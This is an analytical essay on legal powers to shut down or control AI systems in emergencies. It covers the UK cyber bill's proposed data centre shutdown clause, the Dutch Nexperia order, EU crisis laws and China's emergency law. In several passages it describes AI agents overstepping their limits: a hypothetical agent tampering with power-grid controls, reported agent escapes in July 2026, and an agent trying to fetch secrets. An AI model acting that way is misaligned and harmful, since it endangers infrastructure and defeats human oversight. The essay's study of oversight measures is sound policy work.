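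The enforcement powers are also broad. Read literally, the clause would let regulations authorise a minister to close a data centre for skipping its emergency exercises, even when there is no AI emergency. The Lords version adds a subsection on prison sentences without correcting the numbering, so the right to go to the High Court refers to the sentencing provision instead of the enforcement powers. A court would probably recognise this as a mistake, and one more amendment would fix it.

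### Carrying out a shutdown order

New clause 12 would require data centres used for AI to install whatever equipment they need to obey an order, set up secure communication channels with the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would also have to report on the incident and prevent a recurrence. Failing to do these things would be a crime. The clause leaves the technical details to regulations, but the incident in west London suggests what those regulations would have to cover.

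Whoever receives a shutdown order must be able to tell it is genuine, because a forged one would be an easy way to attack everything else in the data centre. The shutdown switch can itself be a weakness. In the Commons debate, published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), one MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China.

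The recipient of a shutdown order must also know which machines to stop. Many data centre operators rent out space and power to companies that own the servers inside, so the operator can't see what the servers are running. A cloud provider knows which customer is using which machines but may not know which model is on them. Only the AI company is sure to know, and in an emergency it may have lost control of its system.

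The AI company could stop the agent by ending the program, which would affect only its own customers. The cloud provider could cut off all the company's machines. The data centre operator could disconnect the network or the power to a whole hall. This would need no help from the AI company, but it might also cut off a hospital's records or a bank's systems. Sobel told MPs that Britain's data centres are concentrated around London, so a wide shutdown there could disrupt many other services.

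Disconnecting the network is usually quicker and easier to reverse than cutting the power. The agent might keep running, but it could no longer reach the electricity companies. Cutting the power requires turning off the backup batteries and generators too, because they keep the machines running when the mains supply fails.

Neither would be enough if the cloud provider's software responded to the failure by restarting the agent at another site, as such software often does, so someone would have to prevent that too. If the agent had left programs on the electricity companies' computers, those would keep running, and engineers would have to find and remove them and restore the control systems' settings. They would need the agent's records to do this. The clause does not require anyone to keep those records, whereas the American AI Kill Switch Act would.

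Ministers can't solve these problems during an emergency. The Civil Contingencies Act would probably let them order the shutdown, but they can't use it to make data centres install equipment or practise years in advance. Ministers can make regulations under the Act only when an emergency is happening or imminent, and the regulations last at most 30 days. The preparation that new clause 12 requires is therefore a more useful addition to British law than the shutdown power.

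### The Lords amendment and the government's refusal

The Commons debated new clause 12 on 16 June, four days after the US Commerce Secretary's order against Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, cited that order as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on American technology. The bill went to the Lords the next day without the clause.

Clement-Jones took up the proposal there with Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer. Their text, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), applies to any AI system "deployed on a substantial scale", not only to one in a data centre. It puts the same duties on AI companies as on data centre operators, and anyone who breaks them could face up to two years in prison. This addresses the difficulty of finding the right machines, because AI companies know where their models are running and would have to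 be ready to stop them.

A separate amendment from Kidron went further and would require AI products covered by the bill to get approval from the AI Security Institute before anyone could offer them in Britain. Sobel planned his own bill, which would effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI.

On 11 September Andy Burnham's government rejected the shutdown power. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, as reported in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for developing their products safely and that the bill would strengthen cyber defences, including those of data centres. Officials were still considering whether the most serious risks needed further targeted measures.

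### Would a local shutdown be pointless?

The government's objection is strong for some dangers. A shutdown in London would not stop a criminal abroad from using a model to write malicious software, or stop people from running open-weight models, which anyone can download. If an agent attacks Britain from a data centre in another country, the only effective measures within Britain are to block its connections or disconnect its targets.

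But the statement is mostly about blocking access to models, which would be a cut-off order, whereas Sobel's and Clement-Jones's amendments are both for stopping a particular system that is already doing damage. In the electricity example, shutting down the agent in west London could save the power supply of two million homes, even if the same model is still serving American customers from Virginia, unless that copy is attacking too. Similarly, recalling contaminated food in Britain is worthwhile even though it doesn't protect people in France.

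How much a local power could achieve depends on how much of the AI that Britain uses runs in Britain. Some of it does, since the big American cloud companies have data centres there. But Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, notes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, and many British users' requests go to machines abroad. The headline of Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, comes from a British cloud company, which similarly argued that a shutdown power does not help if Britain's essential services depend on foreign technology that another government can cut off.

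The government did not mention that shutdowns also affect defenders, who use the same models as attackers. Smith notes that security researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. A minister who shut down a widely used model could leave British companies less able to repair the damage. This is a reason to keep the power narrow and to stop one customer's agent before shutting down a whole model, but it doesn't justify having no power.

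The government's position was also inconsistent. A week before the refusal, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. If blocking access in Britain is futile because models remain available elsewhere, the same objection applies to those powers.

### National security directions in the bill

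Ministers could have defended their refusal better by pointing to Part 4 of their own bill, which lets the Secretary of State issue directions for national security purposes to one regulated organisation or a whole class of them. A minister described this power to a Commons committee in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). Regulated organisations include operators of essential services, certain digital and managed service providers, and suppliers that a regulator has designated as critical. When the government introduced the bill in November 2025, its press release gave isolating high-risk systems as an example of what it could demand. Under that version, an organisation that disobeyed could be fined £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

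In the electricity example, a minister could direct the six companies to disconnect the agent, which would protect the companies even if the agent were running in Virginia. The minister might also be able to direct the data centre operator to isolate the machines, because the bill regulates larger data centres. Nobody would need to declare an emergency or show a catastrophic risk. It is more doubtful whether the minister could direct the AI company. Kidron proposed an amendment just to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service includes chatbots and large language models.

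The government widened these powers over the summer. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments and quotes Lord Holmes as saying they would set up a regime for high-risk suppliers and could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing technology contracts. Ministers could also order essential services to stop using technology from companies they consider a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to 'hostile states' face UK block* (2026). This would work much like a cut-off order, but the government would give it to customers instead of the supplier.

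Parliament has less control over directions than over emergency regulations. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise even directions the government redacted for security reasons, and the minister said yes. A later government letter described laying copies before Parliament as only its "default position", and Spencer complained that this was not quite the same answer (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)).

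### The October amendment and the bill's progress

On 19 October the government proposed its own AI clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause was meant to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and that detailed regulations would follow consultation with industry. Smith, who opposes the clause, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. She objects that ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments. She also argues that more regulation could further delay British access to new models, citing research that found 7% of model releases were delayed or withheld in the UK compared with the US.

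This clause gives the government information but no way to stop anything. It would still have been useful after the July escapes, when companies took weeks or months to disclose some incidents. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, Miller argues that the clause is too narrow. It applies when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, but many businesses have no oversight of their agents in the first place. At Miller's company, HelmGuard, the company's defences stopped an agent that tried to fetch secrets from live systems. Because no incident resulted, the bill would not require the company to report the attempt. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

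MPs debated the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November and rejected one of them, Lords Amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The vote sent the bill back to the Lords for further exchange between the two Houses before royal assent. The government has not accepted a shutdown power, so in an AI emergency this winter ministers would probably have to use the Civil Contingencies Act. Nobody has ever made the regulations this would require, and data centres have never practised for them.

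## The Nexperia takeover and the European Union's crisis rules

British ministers have never used the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act, but in September 2025 the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to control decisions at Nexperia. The company, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not the advanced chips that run AI models. The case is still a rare example of a European government giving a technology company an order under an emergency law, and the order set off a shortage of the goods it was meant to protect. The European Union had adopted its own crisis rules for chips two years earlier but did not activate them.

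### The Goods Availability Act

The Act was originally meant to keep goods available in case of war, danger of war or related extraordinary circumstances, according to its text in the official law gazette (Staatsblad, *Wet van 10 Juli 1952*, 1952). In presenting the bill to parliament, the Dutch government argued that without the Act it would have to either requisition goods on a large scale, and so pay for them and look after them, or wait and risk losing them. Under the Act, ministers could leave goods with their owners and control what the owners did with them.

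Any minister who judged it necessary could issue an order, with the agreement of the economics minister. The order could:

- forbid changes to a good, its condition, its location or the way it was used, unless the minister gave written permission
- require particular changes to any of these
- forbid anyone to consume or process the good without permission
- require the holder to maintain it properly

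An order also bound later owners and could require action outside the Netherlands. The state had to compensate holders for their losses. Inspectors could enter premises and demand documents. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed an order faced up to two years in prison.

Parliament last changed the substance of the Act in 2005. The current version allows orders to keep goods available "in preparation for" emergencies, and it doesn't require a declaration or a vote in parliament. In written answers to members of parliament, economics minister Vincent Karremans said that no specific emergency had to be in sight, as long as one was conceivable, and that a serious threat to economic security could count (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). On that reading, a minister could probably invoke the Act whenever an important factory seemed likely to leave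 the country.

The Act might cover some of an AI company's assets. The 1952 text defined goods as all things, "tangible as well as intangible", and according to Wikiwand's *Goods Availability Act* the current definition covers physical things and property rights. A minister could therefore forbid a company to ship its servers abroad or transfer its patents. Model weights are a harder case, because a computer file is neither a physical thing nor a property right in itself. The minister might have to rely on the copyright in the file, if there is any, or on the machines that store it. The power to require changes in how a good is used could perhaps let a minister order a data centre to run particular work on its computers, but that would be a new use of the Act.

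### Whether anyone had used it before

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the Nexperia order as the first under the Goods Availability Act since it came into force. Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025) also reported that the government had never used the Act before. The Dutch government's announcement, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), called the step "highly exceptional" but didn't say it was the first use of the Act.

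An order addressed to one holder takes effect when officials deliver it, and the 1952 text required publication only for general orders, so an old, forgotten order may exist. But the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025) records that the ministry appointed its own economic security staff as inspectors under the Act only on 30 September 2025, the day of the Nexperia order, which is consistent with nobody having used the law before then.

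### The order of 30 September 2025

Nexperia was part of the Dutch chipmaker NXP until NXP sold it to Chinese investors in 2017. The Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority in December 2019. Britain later forced Nexperia to sell a chip factory in Wales, and Germany excluded it from some subsidies, according to a timeline in a letter to the Dutch parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025). From late 2023, Nexperia and the Dutch economics ministry held voluntary talks about how to ease security concerns about the company.

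On 18 September 2025 the ministry received reports that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was improperly moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled. The ministry also heard of advanced plans to close or greatly shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites once enough had been moved. On 25 September Karremans decided in principle to act, and he issued the order five days later.

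The order lasted up to a year. Taylor Wessing summarises it as a ban on changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff. Karremans described a narrower power in a letter of 14 October, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He wrote that he could block decisions that might harm the company's production capacity, its knowledge or its future as a Dutch and European business, while ordinary production continued.

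A second letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 19 November, rejected reports that the state had taken over Nexperia or its management. Karremans compared the state's role to a supervisor's. He was right about the legal form, since the order transferred no shares and replaced no managers, but it let him veto any major decision, which gave him a good deal of control. The letters do not mention any decision that he blocked.

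Karremans did not announce the order, citing commercially sensitive information. It became public on 12 October through third parties, and he wrote to parliament two days later. He argued afterwards that the more people knew, the more likely the company's assets were to disappear before he could protect them. This is a good reason for secrecy before an order, when a warning could defeat it, but a much weaker reason for the twelve days of secrecy that followed. The Dutch government had already told China about the order on 30 September.

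Members of parliament asked Karremans why he had chosen this law. He replied that his officials had examined several measures and found the Act the only suitable and proportionate one, but he refused to publish the legal advice. In an earlier set of answers, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans, 2025), he explained that the proposed European rules on screening foreign investment would not have helped, because they cover planned investments and takeovers. Wingtech already owned Nexperia, which the Netherlands had let Chinese investors buy, and the danger came from what the chief executive was doing inside the company.

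### The court acted a day later

On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, to investigate the company. The court provisionally suspended Zhang within about a day. After a hearing it confirmed the suspension for the length of the proceedings, appointed a non-executive director with a casting vote, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under a custodian's management.

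The court's measures went much further than the minister's order, removing the chief executive and leaving Wingtech, the owner, with almost no voting power. The court relied on ordinary company law, after finding well-founded reasons to doubt that Nexperia was being run properly. Karremans insisted that the two procedures were legally separate, although the state joined the case to explain its order.

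It is unclear whether the Netherlands needed both the minister's order and the court's measures. In the Tweede Kamer's 4 December debate, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, Pieter Grinwis of the Christian Union asked why Karremans had not suspended his order as soon as the court suspended Zhang. The question is a strong one because when Karremans did suspend the order in November, he gave the court's measures as one of his reasons, and most of them had been in place since early October.

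But on 30 September he could not have known what the court would do. A court's provisional measures can also end early, and the Enterprise Chamber's task is to protect the company, not Europe's supply of chips. These points justify issuing the order, but they are less convincing as reasons to keep it fully in force for seven weeks while China was restricting exports.

### China's export controls and the carmakers

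On 4 October China told the Netherlands that, from that day, chips leaving Nexperia's Chinese sites would need an export licence. The control applied only to Nexperia. It was not formally a ban, but customers couldn't tell how the licensing process worked or how long it would take.

Nexperia was especially vulnerable because it makes its chips in two steps. Factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers. Most of these then go to China, Malaysia or the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. The Dutch government could order the first step kept in Europe, but it could not control Chinese export licences for chips packaged in China.

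The shortage spread quickly because carmakers use these cheap chips widely. Honda had to stop making some of its cars and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Karremans acknowledged that some customers' production had stopped and that his order was part of the reason for China's measure.

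The main dispute about the case is whether the minister should have foreseen China's retaliation. He told parliament that officials had considered various scenarios and had designed the order so that production and exports could continue. That design protected supply from side effects of the order itself but not from retaliation. He declined to describe the planning for Chinese countermeasures, so nobody outside government can judge how thorough it was. In the December debate, Laurens Dassen of the pro-European party Volt accepted the need to intervene but compared the minister to a driver who had accelerated without updating the navigation. Ouafa Oualhadj of the liberal party D66 pointed out the irony that production faltered only after the intervention.

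The minister defended the order by saying that Nexperia was the last producer of this kind of chip with capacity in Europe, and that without the order Europe would soon have lost its step in production. Europe would then have depended on China for both steps, instead of each side needing the other. If his information was right, he accepted a brief shortage to avoid permanent dependence. The Enterprise Chamber's findings give his account some independent support, but much of the evidence remains confidential, and the court-ordered investigation has not yet established whether there was mismanagement.

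Critics also suspected American pressure. On 29 September the United States had published a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and Wingtech was on the list. Karremans said that American officials had played no part in his decision, and that earlier talks had mainly concerned Dutch worries about the rule's effect on Nexperia. Dassen replied that Americans had warned the ministry in June that Nexperia's chief executive had no future at the company. Such a warning could have influenced officials without being an instruction.

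### Suspension without a settlement

Diplomacy, much of it between other countries, eased the crisis. The United States and China announced on 1 November that they had agreed on resuming exports, and China began to grant exceptions to its controls. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act Wbg 6th of November 2025* (2025), a set of questions and answers, describes the suspension as a constructive step in response to China's goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell the minister if it moved means of production or knowledge between its sites.

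Wingtech did not regain control when the order was suspended, because the court's measures stayed in place. The company also remained divided. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese factory and accused the Chinese unit of ignoring its instructions. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The judges found signs that Zhang had changed strategy without internal consultation under the threat of sanctions, and that the company had stopped following its agreements with the ministry.

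IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Nexperia's interim chief executive still expected the main shortages to last until the end of the year. The order was in full force for seven weeks, but its effects on supply have lasted more than a year.

The owners and managers have since taken the dispute to courts in China and the Netherlands. Wingtech sued in China in May for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets in August. On 2 November the same court barred Nexperia entities and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026) reports that Nexperia has brought a $2 billion claim in Amsterdam, accusing Wingtech and others of building a rival supply chain.

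Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reported that on 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, Zhang and others to stop interfering in the business. By Wingtech's account, most breaches carry fines of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that the court-appointed officials proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. The officials deny that they are currently seeking to divide Nexperia, but say they may look for investors. Wingtech will appeal, and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

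The Dutch state may also have to pay compensation to Wingtech, which is preparing an international arbitration claim and puts its losses at more than $8 billion. Techzine's *Wingtech eist miljarden van Nederland na ingreep bij Nexperia* cites a lawyer, Onno Hennis, who doubts that Wingtech would recover the full amount. One reason is that the court stepped in almost immediately, so the state can argue that the court's measures caused the losses. The court's quick intervention made the order look redundant, which weakens the political case for it but could help the state in arbitration.

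Karremans told parliament that the government was highly unlikely to use the Act again, but he told the Guardian that he would do it all again.

### The European rules and what each could reach

In the December debate, Dassen asked which instruments were available at European level, and several existed on paper. Karremans had already said his order was separate from the EU's Chips Act, and neither of his letters in October and November proposed activating it. Four EU laws contain rules for crises or urgent cases that might apply to AI.

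| EU law | Who decides | AI model | Computing capacity | Goods and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips Act (2023) | Council, on a Commission proposal | No | No | Chips, from certain factories only |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act (2024) | Council, on a Commission proposal | Only by purchase from a willing seller | Only by purchase from a willing seller | Crisis-relevant goods, but not chips |
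| Data Act (2023) | The public body that needs the data | Doubtful | No | Data that companies hold |
| AI Act (2024), article 46 | National market surveillance authority | Permits use but cannot compel supply | No | No |

The Council consists of ministers from the member states, and the Commission is the EU's executive. No single official can activate either of the first two laws, whereas under the Dutch Act one minister acted within twelve days of the first warning.

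### The crisis stage of the Chips Act

The EU wrote the Chips Act after the shortages of the pandemic years. Most of it concerns investment, but its last part sets up monitoring and a "crisis stage". The crisis stage can be activated only if serious disruptions to supply or obstacles to trade cause significant shortages, and those shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products for critical sectors, seriously harming those sectors. The Commission assesses the evidence and consults a board of national representatives before proposing activation, and the Council votes by qualified majority. Activation lasts up to twelve months, and the Council can extend it.

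The Commission can then demand information from companies in the supply chain, buy chips on behalf of member states, and issue priority-rated orders, which resemble rated orders under the American DPA. A company must put such an order ahead of its other contracts, and the regulation protects it from liability to the customers who have to wait. But the Commission can give these orders only to factories with special status under the Act, or to companies that accepted the possibility when they took public money, whereas the DPA covers almost any company that sells what the government needs.

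The EU did not activate the crisis stage over Nexperia, and there is no sign that it has done so since. The case for activating it would have been arguable at best. Carmakers had run short of chips, but the Act's list of critical sectors includes transport, health, energy and defence, not car manufacturing, so officials would have had to show that halted production lines were seriously harming transport.

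Priority orders would not have addressed the shortage either. Nexperia's European factories were making wafers, and the shortage arose in China, where the Commission can't give orders. A binding order to Nexperia would only have moved one customer ahead of another in a queue for chips that were waiting for a Chinese licence. The power to demand information could have been more useful, because officials might have learned which companies had chips in stock and which were about to run out.

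The crisis stage would do little to help a government get computing capacity for AI. It covers chips and the materials used to make them, not the cloud services or data centres that use them. Manufacturers in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and a European priority order cannot bind those manufacturers.

### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

When countries closed their borders and hoarded masks in 2020, the EU had no general procedure for keeping goods and workers moving between member states. It adopted the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act in response. The Act has applied since 29 May 2026, so the EU could not use it in the first months of the Nexperia crisis.

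The Act has a vigilance mode for a threat that could become an emergency and an emergency mode for the crisis itself. The Council activates the emergency mode on a proposal from the Commission, for up to six months at a time. The Act then limits the restrictions that member states may put on free movement, and the Commission can ask companies to give priority to certain requests for crisis-relevant goods. A company may decline, but if it accepts, it must keep the commitment, and the Act protects it against claims from other customers.

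This is much weaker than a rated order. It is closer to the agreement that the planners of the American computing reserve had in mind, in which a company chooses to take part and is then bound. Here, though, the company chooses during the crisis, when it knows what the commitment will cost.

The Act excludes semiconductors because the Chips Act already covers them, and it excludes energy and medical products because other EU laws cover those. Even if the Act had applied in time, the Council could not have used it for Nexperia's chips. As semiconductors, AI chips sold on their own are excluded too. Complete servers are less clearly excluded, since a server is a different product from the chips inside it, and the Commission might ask a manufacturer to prioritise them.

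Access to a model is a service, and the Commission can buy crisis-relevant services for member states that ask it to. Several governments could therefore negotiate for a model together, which could help a small country with little bargaining power. Joint buying would not help if the developer refused to sell or its own government had forbidden the sale. The Council does not appear to have activated either mode in the Act's first six months.

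### Emergency data under the Data Act

Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a company that holds data must hand it over if a public body, the Commission or the European Central Bank needs it to respond to a public emergency and can't get it in time by other means. Public emergencies include natural disasters, health emergencies and major cybersecurity incidents. The situation must seriously threaten living conditions or economic or financial stability, or rapidly damage economic assets. An authority must also have determined or officially declared the emergency under EU or national law.

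The request must specify the data, explain why the body needs it and be proportionate. The company has five working days to refuse or ask for changes, for example because it doesn't control the data. Large companies must supply emergency data free of charge. The rules protect trade secrets and do not apply to criminal investigations.

If an AI agent broke into payment systems in three countries and the authorities declared an emergency, they could ask the company that ran it for records of what the agent did, which accounts it entered and what it left behind. Investigators needed this information after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, although that incident was probably not severe enough to count as a public emergency under the Data Act. The Act is well suited to a demand for records, but the demand would be harder to enforce against a company that kept them in the United States and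 had no establishment in Europe.

It is unclear whether a public body could demand the weights of the model itself. The Act defines data as a digital representation of "acts, facts or information", and a lawyer could argue that weights are information in digital form. But the rules are meant to help authorities learn facts during a crisis, and a working model is closer to a product. The protection for trade secrets and the requirement that requests be proportionate would also give the developer strong arguments against handing over the weights. An authority would have little immediate use for them without the computers and engineers to run them, which the Act does not provide.

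Nobody activates these rules centrally, so no single event would show that they are in use. No emergency request to an AI developer appears to have become public.

### The AI Act's urgent exception

The AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or assist the police, to complete a conformity assessment before anyone uses them. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

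Article 46 lets a national authority authorise a particular system before the assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons concerning public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements, and the developer must complete the assessment without undue delay. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object.

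In an urgent case, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation if they apply for it during or after the use. If the application is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. A rescue service could use an untested program to find survivors after an earthquake and apply the next day, but a refusal wouldn't undo the decisions the service had already made.

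This power removes a legal barrier for someone who already has a system, but it doesn't give a government anything that a developer is withholding. It matters only once the assessment is compulsory, which was originally due in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as December 2027. There is no sign that any authority has used the exception.

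### Getting access to a withheld American model

The European powers most like an access order are in another part of the AI Act and are not emergency powers. Under article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its provider for access, including to source code, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. These powers took effect in August 2026. They cover models on the European market, so a developer that offers a model only to American organisations could argue that the rules do not apply to it. The access would also be for inspection, so a hospital or power company under attack couldn't use it to repair its systems.

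In June 2026, two weeks after the new emergency Act began to apply, the US Commerce Department's order cut off European users from two Anthropic models. The reported European response was limited to protests and proposals, and no European authority is reported to have used a legal power to try to restore access.

It is hard to see which power would have worked. Anthropic was obeying an American order backed by criminal penalties, and its models ran on computers under its control. A European order would have required the company to do something its own government had just forbidden. Even if the models had run in a European data centre, the company could have revoked users' access. An order to the data centre's operator might have kept the machines running without keeping the service available.

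Nexperia's Chinese packaging plants put the Dutch government in much the same position. Karremans could keep wafer production in Germany because the factory was there and European governments supported him, but he had to negotiate for the finished chips. Emergency powers over a European cloud provider or data centre might secure computing capacity that is already in Europe, and the Dutch Act is better suited to that than any of the EU's new laws. Access to a model that stays with a foreign developer would depend on the same kind of bargaining as access to the chips in China.

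## China's emergency response system and AI

European governments had little control over models that run abroad. The Chinese government rarely has that problem, because the leading American developers don't offer their models in China and most people there use services from Chinese companies. It also doesn't need to declare an emergency for most of the orders it might give. Chinese agencies write emergency plans with graded levels of response, and officials can use broad powers as soon as they start a response.

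### Plans and response levels

The main statute is the Emergency Response Law, which dates from 2007. The current version, the NPC Standing Committee's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), took effect on 1 November 2024. (The committee acts for the National People's Congress, China's legislature, between its yearly sessions.) The law defines an emergency as a sudden natural disaster, accident, public health incident or public security incident (such as terrorism) that causes or may cause serious social harm and calls for emergency measures.

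Officials grade warnings in four colours, from blue to red, and responses in four levels. A county government can start a response. The bill's final text, as given in Wei (2024), a comparison of its drafts, requires a government that starts a response to state the incident, the level, the expected duration and the measures. In January 2020 every mainland province started a top-level public health response within about a week, but China never declared a national state of emergency.

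China's constitution provides for a state of emergency, which the law reserves for when the usual measures have failed. *The Rule of Law in Administrative Procedure under a State of Emergency* (Liu and Pan, 2024) notes that China lacks legislation on states of emergency, and says this is partly why some officials observe due process only in form. The formal declaration is therefore the least developed part of the system.

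The checks on an ordinary response are light. Measures must be proportionate, and officials must choose the available measure that does the least damage to people's rights. Governments must promptly file their emergency decisions with the local people's congress, but they don't need its approval. The government that started a response ends it once the threat is under control, with no fixed time limit. By contrast, British emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them.

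The NPC Standing Committee's *Explanation on Revising the Emergency Response Law* (2024), which the government first presented in December 2021, says that unclear protections had made it easy to harm the rights of organisations and individuals. According to the health researcher Cao Yanlin, local governments were also unsure early in the Covid-19 outbreak whether to apply the Emergency Response Law or the infectious diseases law, and later relied mainly on the infectious diseases law.

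### What the law could require of an AI company

A government at county level or above can requisition equipment, facilities, sites and vehicles in an urgent emergency. It must return them afterwards and pay fair compensation. This power clearly covers servers and data centres, and it goes further than a rated order under the US Defense Production Act, which leaves the company in charge of its machines.

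It is less clear whether officials could requisition model weights. One article of the law extends requisition to "other properties", which could include a computer file. The article on responding to an incident refers to other materials, a term that fits masks and generators better than files. It also lets officials require producers of emergency supplies to keep producing, and organisations that provide public services such as medical care and transport to provide those services. Officials might argue that a widely used AI model is a public service, but the article doesn't list AI among its examples.

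Officials can also require people with particular expertise to help after an accident, whereas the DPA's priority power excludes employment contracts. They can demand any information they need for the response, unless another law provides otherwise.

After an accident, a natural disaster or a public health incident, officials can ban or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, and stop business activities that might spread the harm. These are the powers closest to a shutdown order. In a public security incident, officials can control the electricity supply to a particular area.

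Suppose the AI agent in the British example, which was tampering with electricity companies' control systems, ran from a data centre in Hangzhou. Officials could treat the tampering as an accident, because China's national plan counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents. They could order the data centre to stop the agent even if it were a prototype with no customers. Britain's new clause 12 would not cover such a prototype. The Chinese law has no special test for AI that would let a company argue that the law doesn't apply to its system.

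The law's own penalties are modest. A company that disobeys must correct its conduct. It also faces administrative penalties if the consequences are serious, and prosecution if it has committed a crime. If its failure to take precautions leads to a relatively large incident, officials can close the business and fine it up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000). Closure would hurt a large AI company far more than the fine.

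Legal power alone would not stop every system. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where stopping an AI agent was an option, people mostly lacked the technical capacity to do it rather than the authority, and broad powers do little to fix that.

### Mobilisation for national defence

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is more like a conventional emergency law because its strongest powers require a formal decision. If China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened, the NPC Standing Committee decides whether to mobilise all or part of the country, and the president issues the order. If the threat is direct and requires an immediate response, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures before the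 committee decides, reporting to it as they act.

After mobilisation, the state can requisition civilian resources if its reserves cannot meet the need in time. The law defines civilian resources as the facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that organisations and individuals use for production, services and daily life. Owners must accept requisition, and the state must return what it can and compensate them. The state can also impose controls on whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks.

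A data centre easily fits this definition, but model weights raise the same doubt as before. That doubt might matter little in a war, because a government that controlled the data centre and the network would already control the model in practice. No mobilisation order under this law has become public.

### AI in the national emergency plan

The Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, replacing one from 2005. The plan, printed in full by Zhengzhou Daily (2025), mentions "artificial intelligence security" once, in a long list of things officials should monitor that also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, food safety, plant pests and the movement of people.

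Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, read this list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. They may be right, but the list also includes plant pests, so inclusion is weak evidence of how severe an event officials expect. The plan's separate list of incident types, which does not include AI, matters more for deciding who responds. An AI incident would have to be classified as another type, most likely a cybersecurity, data security or information security accident. The plan assigns coordination of those accidents to the Party's central cyberspace office, which operates as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

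Under the plan, officials should decisively raise the response level for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and unusual, and need not wait for the damage to reach the usual threshold. This instruction suits AI well, but the plan leaves the conditions for each level to more specialised plans, and no published plan defines a national AI emergency.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of its risks and respond to emergencies, according to Zhang and colleagues. His call was a political instruction that gave officials no new legal power. It endorsed work already under way. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, had published a draft guide to AI emergencies four months earlier.

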